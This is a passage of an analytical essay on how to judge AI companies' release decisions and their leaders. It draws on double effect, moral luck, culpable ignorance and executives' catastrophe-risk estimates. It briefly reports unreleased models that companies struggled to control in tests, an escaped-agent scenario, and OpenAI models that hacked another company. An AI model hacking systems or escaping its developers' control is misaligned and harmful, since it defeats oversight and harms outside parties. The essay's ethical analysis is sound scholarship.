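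The gap between what companies have and what they release seems to be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in tests. Mills reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

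If developers keep their strongest models internal, they will score better on released capability, but the danger may not fall. Staff and their AI agents would still use those models, including to build stronger ones, and a thief or an escaped agent would have more capability to use. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases.

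A count of releases leaves out the good that unreleased models can do. If a mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that has been open for more than 150 years, everyone could read the proof, even if hardly anyone could use the model.

Companies also change the world through their research. In 2017 eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, including the ones OpenAI built for ChatGPT. A test of Google's own models would not measure this influence, whether Google deserves credit or blame for it. Capabilities can also spread against a developer's wishes. Anthropic says that competitors have tried to distil Claude by training their own models on its answers, a method that can spread a capability from a closed model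 to an open one.

Lobbying has effects as large as those of releases, but they don't show up in a model's capabilities. Anthropic's draft federal bill and OpenAI's support for a liability shield in Illinois might each have changed what every American developer is allowed to release. A company that releases models cautiously but backs a bad bill could do more harm than one that releases them carelessly and doesn't lobby.

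### What a better measure would include

Released capability should remain part of the measure because it is the part that outsiders can check without anyone's cooperation. The measure needs several additions, starting with who has access. At each stage of access, from internal use to open weights, an assessor would ask what the model can do with the safeguards in place at that stage. For open weights, she should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, as Wallace and colleagues did. For internal use, she should ask what the company's own agents can access.

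She would then compare the result with the models already on the market, to see what this release adds, and with what existed at a fixed date, such as the start of 2024, to see how far the whole industry has moved. Anthropic's defence of Fable in June could easily pass the market comparison even if the fixed-date comparison looked bad.

A fair measure should also include benefits, and it should give more weight to results than to promises or activity. For Glasswing, that means counting flaws repaired rather than flaws found. For biology, it means counting the research that scientists finished or had to abandon, as well as the attacks that the filters prevented, though no one will ever be able to count those reliably.

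Reversibility deserves its own entry because it determines how much harm a mistake will do. DeepSeek's R1 is far less capable than Fable 5, but DeepSeek cannot correct or withdraw the copies people have downloaded. Anthropic, by contrast, replaced a faulty filter in under three weeks. A modest capability that nobody can withdraw may therefore deserve more caution than a greater one on a company's own servers. Research and lobbying are too different from models to fit into the same score, so the assessor would do better to report them separately.

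Much of this depends on information that only the companies have. Outsiders can download R1 and test it, but three researchers needed an invitation to learn what OpenAI's unreleased models did in July.

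## Does a good aim make a dangerous release permissible?

Even if outsiders knew exactly how much harm a release would do, the executive who approved it might say that she was aiming at something good and regretted the harm. Most AI leaders are in roughly this position. They expect some customers to commit fraud or break into computers, and would much rather they didn't.

The best-known account of when this defence works is the doctrine of double effect. Philosophers usually credit it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. In the modern version, a person may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end.

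*Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, by the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2009), describes the standard illustration, in which two pilots on the just side of a war each bomb a military facility beside a children's hospital. In either case, both buildings are destroyed, the same children die, and the war is won. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and knows that the children will die. The terror bomber wants the children dead because their deaths will frighten the enemy into surrendering, and he aims at the facility only because hitting it will cause an explosion big enough to kill them. Most people think that the tactical bomber may be acting permissibly and that the terror bomber is not.

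The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives two traditional lists of conditions. According to the one that the theologian Joseph Mangan drew up in 1949, a person may do something with both a good and a bad effect if:

- the act is good in itself, or at least neutral;
- she intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
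- her reason for allowing the bad effect is grave enough in proportion to it.

The tactical bomber can meet all four conditions if the facility matters enough, but the terror bomber can't, because he intends the deaths and uses them as his means. The other list, from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, adds that anyone who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so.

### Putting a release through the conditions

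Tern is an invented company whose model finds flaws in hospital software. Publishing the model's weights would lead to 100 more repairs than lending the model to the largest software makers, but also to 170 more attacks. Suppose Tern's chief executive, Marta Quill, publishes the weights because she wants as many flaws repaired as possible.

Publishing software is not wrong in itself. Quill doesn't intend the attacks, and the repairs don't depend on them, because defenders find the flaws by running the model. But the extra attacks outnumber the extra repairs, and she could have achieved most of the good more safely. Her release is therefore impermissible under the doctrine, however sincerely she wanted to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about a doctor who treats a kidney stone with a lethal dose of morphine, which isn't justified even if he intends only to relieve the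 pain.

Suppose that a competitor, Otto Lind, publishes an identical model. Lind sells security services to hospitals, and he wants a wave of attacks to frighten them into buying. Like the terror bomber, he needs the harm to happen. His plan would fail if every hospital repaired its software overnight, an outcome that would delight Quill. Under the traditional doctrine, Lind's release would be impermissible even if the balance of benefits and harms were good enough to justify Quill's.

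There is no good evidence that any AI leader reasons like Lind. But people who worry about AI sometimes say that a small disaster, a "warning shot", may finally bring regulation. A leader who released a model hoping for such a disaster would be using its victims as Lind does, but a leader who only noticed afterwards that an accident had helped would not.

OpenAI's practice of releasing models in steps is a harder case, because the company defends it partly as a way to learn how people use and misuse them. But OpenAI only needs people to use the models, not to cause harm with them, and would presumably be glad to find no misuse. However, the philosopher Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine of double effect, in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), also counts against harms that nobody intends, if they come from deliberately affecting the victim for one's own purposes. He thought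 such choices involve an offensive presumption that the victim is available to be used. A chatbot company, for example, deliberately engages its users in conversation. If long conversations feed some users' delusions, then on Quinn's view the company needs a stronger justification for that harm than for an equal harm to a stranger whom one of its users defrauds.

### Proportion and the safer way

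A good aim doesn't help show that the harm is proportionate. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports five things that Catholic writers consider, including how certain the harm is and how far it depends on the act, which is close to marginal risk. The assessment should also include the effects on other companies. Amodei doesn't intend to speed up the whole field by leading at the frontier, but he foresees it, so he has to count it among the harms of Anthropic's strategy, along with any misuse of Claude.

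In *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Melissa Moschella (2023) treats proportion largely as a matter of fairness, which she tests by the Golden Rule. She argues that it is usually impossible to subtract harms from benefits, because goods such as life, knowledge and friendship have no common unit. An air force may not bomb a tiny, unimportant munitions factory in a crowded city, even if it intends no civilian deaths. A commander who disagrees should ask himself whether he would still give the order if a camp holding his own captured soldiers stood next door. Quill could ask herself whether she would publish the weights if her father were on a ventilator in one of the exposed hospitals.

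This is a useful question to put to AI companies, since their shareholders and customers get much of the benefit from a model, while someone defrauded with its help may never have used it. It is less useful when a release gives millions of people a tiny chance of being harmed, because most people accept tiny risks to their own families every day, and the Golden Rule provides no threshold for when the risks become too large.

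Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers who foresee civilian deaths must also make some sacrifice of their own to reduce them. He admired the Free French pilots who flew low over occupied France to hit factories more accurately, although this made their planes easier targets for German gunners. Anthropic made a sacrifice of this kind when it kept Mythos from general release for four months. OpenAI did some of the necessary work before publishing gpt-oss by retraining the model to find out how dangerous an outsider could make it. DeepSeek published its safety tests of R1 eight months after it released the weights, so outsiders could not tell at the time whether it had looked for a safer way to release them.

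However, a safer alternative must achieve the same good. Restricted access would not let a hospital run a model on confidential records without sending them to anyone, nor would it stop a few companies from deciding who may use AI. Liang Wenfeng could therefore argue that DeepSeek had no safer way to achieve what it wanted, but he would still need to show that the good was worth the harm.

### Calling a harm a side effect

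Outsiders who apply the doctrine also have to decide what a company intended, and their answers may depend on whether they already disapprove. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme that will harm the environment, saying he doesn't care about the environment at all. Of those asked, 82% said he harmed it intentionally. When the programme would help the environment and the chairman was just as indifferent, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. So critics who say an AI company means to do harm, and admirers who call the same harm an unfortunate side effect, may both be expressing a verdict they had already reached.

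Sometimes the harm is so close to what the company provides that "side effect" seems the wrong term. In January 2026, users of the social network X were using xAI's model Grok to turn photographs of real women into sexual images. The pictures themselves were the harm to the women, yet xAI could say that it intended only to give users the pictures they asked for. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and they have not agreed on a solution.

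### Thomson's pilot and Scanlon's diagnosis

The doctrine has lost much of its support among philosophers. McMahan, who defends the relevance of intention, thinks the doctrine is probably now a minority view. As an editor of the journal *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, he saw papers by younger philosophers that dismissed it in a footnote.

Judith Jarvis Thomson made the most influential objection. Suppose one of the two pilots asks in advance whether he may bomb the facility. A believer in the doctrine would apparently have to reply that it depends on what he intends. Thomson called this "a queer performance". She thought the pilot should decide by considering the facts about the target, the children and the war, and did not need to examine his own intentions. It would be just as odd for Quill's safety committee to read her test results and tell her that she could publish the weights as long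 as she was doing it to help the patients.

Thomson believed that people confuse whether an act is permissible with whether it shows the agent to be a bad person. Imagine a dying patient who wants the only drug that will relieve his pain, even though it will also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and relishes the thought of his death. That is a serious fault in her, but she may still give him the drug, because he shouldn't have to wait for a kinder doctor.

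In his half of *Intention and Permissibility* (Scanlon and Dancy, 2000), T. M. Scanlon tried to explain the confusion. People use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise how somebody else decided. If a man breaks a promise for money, they may criticise him for thinking money was a good enough reason, but the act was wrong because he had promised. In the same way, Scanlon argues, terror bombing is wrong because the civilians are not a military target, so the usual justification for deadly force in war doesn't apply. The pilot's intention shows that he reasoned badly, but it isn't what makes the bombing wrong.

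On this view, frightened hospitals' demand for Lind's services can't justify any attack. But if the repairs alone justify publishing the weights, Lind may publish them too.

Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, held that intention matters in several other ways, which the philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer (2010) summarises in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*. Knowing what a person wants helps us predict what she will do next. Intention also affects an act's meaning, Scanlon's term for the significance, to the agent and to others, of her willingness to do it for the reasons she had. For Scanlon, blame is a response to that meaning. A Mafioso who pays for his dinner only to show off has acted permissibly, but he has shown the restaurant owner no respect.

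Prediction is probably the most useful of these when judging AI companies. A regulator who knew Lind's aims would examine his next release more closely than Quill's, even if this year's models were identical. Aims also help predict what someone will do after behaving well. Allan Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, describes a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the publicity. The tyrant does what morality requires, but his other prisoners can't count on the same treatment when there is no publicity to gain. Similarly, a company that withholds a dangerous model to impress the public makes the right decision about that model, but gives people little reason to trust its next decision.

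Scanlon also accepts that intention can affect permissibility indirectly, when others deal with someone only because they trust her aims. A man who feigns concern for a rich relative's health in the hope of an inheritance acts wrongly because he is misleading the relative. The complaint about Anthropic's "safety branding" has the same structure. If the company's leaders had professed aims they didn't hold, researchers who joined because of those aims would have a grievance even if Claude never harmed anyone.

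### What defenders of intention reply

McMahan thinks Thomson has misdescribed the conversation with the pilot. Someone who wants to act permissibly usually hasn't formed an intention yet, so she has none to examine. The terror bomber, however, already has a plan and wants to know whether he may kill children to frighten their country into surrender. McMahan sees nothing odd in telling him no. William FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, also argues that Thomson's objection rests on a misunderstanding. He distinguishes types of act from the particular acts that individuals perform, so the doctrine need not depend on each agent's character.

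McMahan's main challenge to Scanlon involves a third bomber. This pilot's enemy holds regular referendums on its unjust war and will surrender automatically if support falls far enough. He bombs a district full of civilians who support the war, and their side loses the vote. He has killed as many innocent people as each of the other two bombers and won the same just war, without terrorising anyone. Most people would still condemn him, and a believer in double effect can easily explain why, since he killed civilians as a means to victory.

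Scanlon can reply that these voters are not a military target either, but then he needs to explain why that matters so much. McMahan points out that military advantage is valuable only because of the just cause it serves. If the cause can justify deaths that accompany a military success, it is hard to see why it can't justify deaths that achieve the cause directly, unless intention makes the difference.

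Lillehammer raises a different difficulty, about acts that are partly defined by their intention. Suppose someone truthfully tells your friends about your disastrous audition for a talent competition, just to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks the aim of humiliating you is enough to explain why this is wrong. Lying is similar. Anthropic's letter to Congress, which played down Claude's hacking, was a deception only if its writers meant to mislead; otherwise it was a mistake. Intention therefore seems to matter more to the permissibility of what AI leaders say than of what they release.

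Ralph Wedgwood defends a weaker doctrine, which may be easier to accept. He holds that the reason against causing a harm is normally stronger when the harm is intended, but that other reasons can still outweigh it. Lind would need a better balance of benefits over harms than Quill to justify publishing, but he might conceivably have it.

Philosophers who leave intention out struggle to explain why the third bomber is worse than the tactical one, while those who include it have trouble saying why it should matter to the victims, who die either way. McMahan concedes that if he were designing morality from scratch, it might not occur to him to make intention relevant. He keeps it because it explains many firm convictions better than the alternatives do. In *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Karol Wołk (2025) finds Scanlon's framework a workable replacement for the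 doctrine but suspects that Scanlon underrates how useful the doctrine is in particular dilemmas.

This dispute matters less than one might expect for anyone judging AI companies from outside. McMahan imagines a commander choosing a pilot for a justified raid. One candidate means well but would probably miss the target, and the other is highly skilled but would drop the bomb in order to kill the children in the hospital. McMahan thinks that the skilled pilot would be acting impermissibly, but that the commander may send him anyway because the raid's success matters much more than the pilot's intentions. By the same reasoning, a regulator who has to choose between a well-meaning company with poor safeguards and a cynical one with good safeguards may license the cynical one. She should keep inspecting it, though, because its aims are a reason to expect trouble later.

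### Weber's two ethics

In *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture published in 1919, the sociologist Max Weber considered what sort of person should hold power over others. He contrasted two attitudes. A person with an ethic of conviction (also translated as an "ethic of ultimate ends") does what she believes is right and leaves the results to God. If the results are bad, she blames the world or other people's stupidity. A person with an ethic of responsibility answers for the results she could have foreseen, and she plans for people's ordinary failings.

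Under an ethic of responsibility, the head of an AI company has to expect customers who lie, thieves who want her models' weights and executives who sign reports without reading them. If she knew that criminals would use her model for fraud, she is partly responsible for it.

Most AI leaders appeal to responsibility for results, as Amodei does when he defends the race to the top by its likely effects. Most campaigners for a pause also argue from results, but an engineer who refuses to work on frontier models regardless of the effect is acting from conviction.

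Weber would not have thought this settled the matter in the leaders' favour, because he believed that no system of ethics can determine when a good end justifies dangerous means. He was also scathing about people who preach peace and then call for one last act of violence to end all violence, and compared them to officers who told their soldiers before every offensive that it would be the last. An AI company that always needs one more powerful model before it can slow down is reasoning in much the same way. Weber also warned that a leader's achievements depend more on the motives of his followers, who expect rewards, than on his own, and this warning applies to any chief executive with shareholders.

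Weber thought a person fit for politics needs both an ethic of conviction and an ethic of responsibility. A mature politician weighs consequences but at some point will refuse to go further, which Weber describes in words attributed to Martin Luther, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Anthropic's refusal to drop its red lines for the Pentagon may be the closest an AI company has come to such a refusal.

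### Risks that nobody agreed to

Weber was talking about politicians, whom voters can remove, but nobody elected the heads of the AI companies. Some of their critics believe neither good aims nor good forecasts can make up for this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared the companies to people playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth, without permission. Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, calls the pursuit of superintelligence an experiment on eight billion people. He argues that they can't give informed consent, because even the developers don't know what they would be consenting to. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

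Much of the support for the objection comes from medical ethics. A researcher who secretly tests a drug on her patients wrongs them, even if she hopes to cure them and the drug works, because she needed their permission.

In 2008 Thomson reached a related conclusion about a bystander who can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. She had once thought it permissible to turn the trolley, but now argued that if the bystander wouldn't sacrifice her own life for the five, she may not sacrifice somebody else's. McMahan thinks this would also rule out tactical bombing, and in practice almost all modern war. AI leaders can say that they would share in any global catastrophe, but they have chosen to take that risk, and they will be extraordinarily rich if things go well.

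The critics need the broad claim that exposing people to a grave risk without their consent is itself wrong. In the paper from 2000, Scanlon considers a narrower rule that one person's injury can't be justified by the advantages others get from it, at least without that person's consent. This rule would condemn Lind, who profits from the attacks, but not Quill, because the repairs she wants don't come from anyone's injury.

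Defenders of the companies can answer that every large technology exposes people to risks they never agreed to. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year, roughly one in 7,000 of the world's population, and many of them are pedestrians, who were never asked whether cars should be built. If everyone exposed to a risk could veto it, there would be no aircraft or power stations, and the people who would have benefited from them would not have consented to go without. Similarly, patients who might die waiting for a drug that AI could have helped to find haven't agreed to a pause in AI development.

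This is a good answer to anyone who demands the consent of each individual, but it doesn't show that the risks of AI are acceptable. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Cars come reasonably close to meeting this condition, because pedestrians also ride in ambulances and eat food that arrives by lorry, while legislatures set speed limits and drivers carry insurance. AI that makes fraud or ordinary hacking somewhat easier could probably fit into a system like that.

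The catastrophic risks are much harder to fit in. Many of the AI researchers Katja Grace surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI. A 10% chance of death is about 700 times the average person's chance of dying on the road in a given year, and after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate. The survey was about AI as a whole, so a company can fairly say that any single release adds much less risk. But a company that hopes to build superintelligence can't say the same of its whole programme.

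If individual consent is impossible, governments are the obvious bodies to decide on people's behalf, though they are an imperfect substitute. President Trump's accord with six AI companies can hardly count as the consent of people in Kenya or Brazil, who would be just as exposed to a global catastrophe. Still, leaders who ask legislators for binding limits, as Amodei has, do more to meet the objection than leaders who only promise to be careful. But legislators can't agree to a risk they don't know about, and Anthropic and OpenAI had not released the models that frightened their employees in November.

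## How should leaders be judged before the results are in?

Voters, investors and regulators have to judge AI leaders now, while nobody knows how the leaders' biggest decisions will turn out. They could wait and judge each decision by its actual results, judge it by the results the leader expected given what she believed at the time, or judge it by the results she should have expected given the evidence she had or could easily have got. These standards usually lead to the same judgment, but a well-known medical example shows how they can lead to different ones.

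### Jackson's three drugs

In *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991), the philosopher Frank Jackson mainly argues that someone who tries to do the most good may still favour her friends and family, because she can better predict what will help them. He also describes a doctor, Jill, whose patient John has a minor but unpleasant skin complaint. Drug A will certainly relieve it, though not completely. One of drugs B and C will cure John and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which.

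Suppose a full cure is worth 100 points, partial relief 80, and death −1,000. Drug A is certain to score 80. Drugs B and C each have an expected score of −450, which is half of 100 plus half of −1,000. Jill should therefore prescribe drug A.

But if the right act is the one with the best actual results, prescribing drug A is wrong, and Jill knows it is wrong, because one of drugs B and C would certainly do better. Someone who judges by actual results can consistently say that Jill acts wrongly without deserving blame, but this doesn't help her decide what to prescribe. Jackson concluded that what a person ought to do depends on the probabilities, and he used the ones she holds when she acts.

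Marta Quill, chief executive of the fictional company Tern, could face the same problem with a new model that finds flaws in hospital software. She can release it to everyone, delay it for six months to finish the safeguards, or restrict it to vetted software makers. She doesn't know whether criminals already have an equally good model. If they do, hospitals need Tern's model at once, and a delay would leave hospitals exposed. If they don't, a general release would arm the criminals, and a delay would let Tern launch safely later. The points in the table represent the good or harm done to hospitals.

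| Quill's choice | Criminals already have such a model | Criminals have nothing like it | Expected score at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 100 | −400 | −150 |
| Delay six months | −400 | 100 | −150 |
| Restrict to vetted partners | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Quill should restrict the model if the odds are even that criminals already have one like it, even though one of the other choices is certain to turn out better. If *p* is the probability that criminals have such a model, a general release has an expected score of 500*p* − 400, which beats the 80 for restricting it only if *p* is above 0.96. By the same arithmetic, she should delay only if *p* is below 0.04.

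Now suppose Quill has heard a rumour and is 98% sure that criminals have such a model. A threat report on her desk, which she hasn't read, gives a 50% chance. She releases the model to everyone, and the criminals did have one. Judged by actual results, she made the best possible choice. She was also right judged by her own beliefs, since releasing had an expected score of 90 and restricting only 80. But on the evidence she should have had, releasing had an expected score of −150, compared with 80 for restricting.

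The available evidence seems the best basis for judging a leader's decision. Neither good luck nor wishful thinking would make the decision count as better, and a regulator could apply the standard before the release. But someone has to judge what the evidence supports. Fred Feldman criticises philosophers who turn to expected results because actual ones are too hard to work out. Expected results may be even harder to work out, since a thorough calculation would have to list every option and every possible outcome, with a probability and a value for each outcome.

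Quill had a report with the odds in it. Real AI leaders have nothing as good for the largest risks, but they have surveys of experts. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers estimated a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The estimate assumed efforts to reduce the risk, and it rose above 20% without them. A leader can disagree with these estimates, but she should know them and be able to explain why she disagrees.

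### Two companies and one gamble

Imagine two more companies, Heron and Plover, which release equally capable models after equally careful testing. Both chief executives know there is about a 5% chance that somebody will use their model to cut off a city's electricity. Nobody tries this with Heron's model, but somebody uses Plover's to cut off a city's power in January, and 300 people die. Plover's chief executive resigns in disgrace, while Heron's continues to give talks about responsible innovation.

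Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem moral luck in a pair of 1976 papers. Nagel defined it as judging a person morally for something that depends largely on factors outside her control. One of his examples was a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement. He has driven recklessly either way, but if people are walking there, he kills them and will probably blame himself for the rest of his life.

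Some argue that luck can't alter blame because people deserve blame only for what they control. Heron's and Plover's chief executives knew the same things and made the same decision. The only difference is whether a stranger chose to attack a power grid, which neither of them controlled. By this reasoning, they are equally to blame. Anyone who accepts this should probably think worse of Heron's chief executive, rather than better of Plover's.

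Nagel found this argument compelling, but he also saw that it is hard to limit. Circumstances are a matter of luck too, and temperament largely is. He pointed out that a man who became a concentration camp officer might have lived harmlessly if the Nazis had never come to power. Nagel thought that if nobody deserves blame for anything that depends on luck, we can blame people for almost nothing. He regarded this as a real paradox and didn't claim to have solved it.

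Williams wrote about a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti. Williams thought only success could justify the choice to the painter himself, who couldn't know in advance whether he would succeed. Even success might not give his family any reason to forgive him. Williams also distinguished two ways of failing. If the painter is injured on the voyage, nobody learns whether he was right to go, but if he reaches Tahiti and paints badly, he was wrong. Anthropic's race to the top is a similar gamble. If the company's methods for controlling AI don't work, the strategy was a mistake, but if an earthquake destroyed its data centres, that would be little evidence of whether the strategy was right.

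Other philosophers have tried to accept the argument about control while still treating the 300 deaths as important. Michael Zimmerman says that the unlucky person is to blame for more things, but not to a greater degree. Plover's chief executive therefore has 300 deaths to answer for, but she is no more at fault than Heron's chief executive. Susan Wolf adds that a decent person accepts a special connection to the harm she causes, even when luck played a part. Plover's chief executive should apologise, help the victims and find out what went wrong, and people could rightly think badly of her if she only remarked that Heron had taken the same chance. It seems sensible to treat AI companies this way, giving Heron and Plover the same grade for the release while recognising that Plover owes its victims a good deal more.

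In practice, nobody can be sure that two companies took equal care, so results are also evidence of how careful each one was. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and that careless developers have a 20% chance of a disaster in a given year, while careful ones have a 5% chance. After a disaster, the chance that the developer was careless rises from 50% to 80%. After a year without one, it falls only to about 46%. A disaster is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean record, and a company that has released ten models without serious harm may overestimate how much this shows about its care.

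Results are useless for judging a gamble with everyone's lives, because nobody would be left to call it a failure if it went wrong. If a company takes a 10% chance of human extinction and humanity survives, people will see a success.

### Leaders who don't know

The chief executives of Heron and Plover both knew the risk they were taking. An executive who sincerely believes his models are harmless doesn't know he is taking a risk, and ignorance is normally an excuse. Nobody blames a host for serving a dish the guest is allergic to if neither of them knew about the allergy.

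Holly Smith examined the exceptions in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In her best-known example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and blinds it. He doesn't know the danger, but he would have known if he had read his medical journals, as he should have. Smith calls the earlier failure a "benighting act" because it leaves him ignorant of the danger. She asks which act he should be blamed for. Failing to read was plainly a fault, but when he turned up the oxygen he was doing his best for the baby. The outcome also depends on luck, since another doctor may skip the same journals and never treat a premature baby.

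Gideon Rosen gave a sceptical answer in papers from 2003 and 2004. If a person does wrong out of ignorance, he argued, she is to blame only if she is to blame for being ignorant. She is to blame for her ignorance only if she is to blame for failing to take reasonable care to find out. If she didn't realise that she was being careless, the same question arises about that ignorance, and so on backwards. The chain ends only at a moment when she knew what she ought to do and deliberately didn't do it. Outsiders can seldom tell whether such a moment occurred, so Rosen concluded that they should seldom be confident that anyone is to blame.

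If Rosen is right, an executive who has never taken the dangers of AI seriously may be less to blame than one who worries about them constantly, even if the first was simply too arrogant to think of checking. William FitzPatrick replied in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008) that people can be to blame for ignorance that results from arrogance, laziness or refusing to listen, even if they never noticed themselves going wrong, provided that they had a fair chance to do better. His argument is more convincing when applied to powerful people, because a chief executive can easily arrange never to hear anything unwelcome.

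Even on Rosen's view, other people can make it harder to plead ignorance. If Tern makes Quill sign a statement that she has read the threat report, she can't skip the report without knowing that she is doing something wrong. A memo from a worried employee, addressed to her by name, has a similar effect.

A leader can disagree with people who worry about AI catastrophe without being culpably ignorant. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who founded AMI Labs, says that any estimate is a wild guess, but that an AI catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). He may be wrong, but he has argued about the subject in public for years and can hardly be accused of failing to examine it.

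### What the leaders say the odds are

People in the industry use "p(doom)" for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Some mean only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, so their estimates are hard to compare.

Dario Amodei's latest dated estimate of AI risk is more than a year old. On 17 September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go really well, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). In January 2026, he rejected "doomerism", including the belief that doom is inevitable, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), and wrote that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. By September, he was calling for a slowdown. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For too long the industry lied" about the risks.

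Elon Musk has long put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 10% to 20%. When *The Economist* asked him in July 2026 whether he still thought so, he didn't deny it, according to 赵's Chinese report of the interview, *马斯克最新访谈：AI可能灭绝人类*. He said he would board a rocket that had the same chance of exploding, and that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to. According to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026), he gave the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company. It would therefore be unfair to judge his answer by that incident. On 23 September he told the Chinese state broadcaster's finance channel, 央视财经 (2026), that there was a 90% chance of a prosperous future and a 10% risk of humans being replaced. On 2 December Vedomosti's *Маск* (2026) reported him saying, without giving a number, that some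 risk of destruction always remains, whether from a natural disaster, a world war or AI.

Sam Altman declines to put a number on the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. On 30 July 2026 he called the odds "very low" but wouldn't offer even a range, and said that anyone who could must be better than him at statistics or at predicting the future (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). In an interview published on 12 September, he said that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would stop development if necessary, whatever his investors wanted (Shontell, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, 2026). These positions don't fit together very well. A very low chance of extinction is still a gamble, so he presumably thinks that some chance is small enough to accept, and he hasn't said how small.

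Google's leaders have been similarly vague. Sundar Pichai said in June 2025 that he was optimistic but that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He expected people to work together to prevent a catastrophe as the risk grew. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind said in August 2026 that the odds of extinction were "not zero", as Royle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*. Axios' 9 September collection of estimates includes none from Mark Zuckerberg, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek or Eddie Wu of Alibaba.

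Some people close to the leaders are blunter about the risk. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote in September 2026 that he thought there was more than a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. His post followed a colleague's resignation over similar fears, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and safety committee, said on a podcast published on 16 November that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He was speaking as a private citizen, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026).

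None of these figures comes from a measurement. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a number like Hubinger's sounds scientific and gives authority to a claim with no data behind it. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, estimates 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". They are right that nobody should treat the difference between 15% and 25% as meaningful. But even a leader who guesses 1% would need to take extraordinary precautions, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

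### Does blaming the worried punish honesty?

A leader who says there is a 25% chance of disaster and carries on can't claim to be unaware of the risk. Most people, and most legal systems, consider it worse to take a grave risk knowingly than to fail to notice it. Amodei therefore seems to deserve more blame than Altman, although their companies build roughly equally powerful models. If Altman had denied the risk, he might seem to deserve even less blame.

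This conclusion is too hasty, partly because Amodei's 25% estimate covers everything that might go wrong with AI, whoever builds it. He could hold that estimate and also believe that Anthropic lowers the risk. Whether it does depends on what its rivals would do without it, but the estimate alone doesn't show that he thinks his own company is imposing a 25% risk on anyone.

The comparison also assumes that leaders believe what they say. A leader who says the risk is very low may have studied the evidence and found it unconvincing. He may have avoided the evidence, like Smith's doctor. Or he may be lying, which means he is knowingly running the risk and deceiving people about it. Amodei has made this last accusation, though against the industry in general. Altman can't claim he was unaware of the warnings, because he was warning about superhuman AI himself in 2015.

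Judging leaders by the beliefs they profess also has a practical problem, because executives will stop giving frank estimates if each one leads to a week of bad headlines. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people treated Hubinger's post as a communications blunder or as a way to market Anthropic through fear. Altman avoided that kind of trouble in July by giving no figure. Yet the public needs these estimates, especially from people who have seen models that nobody outside the companies can use.

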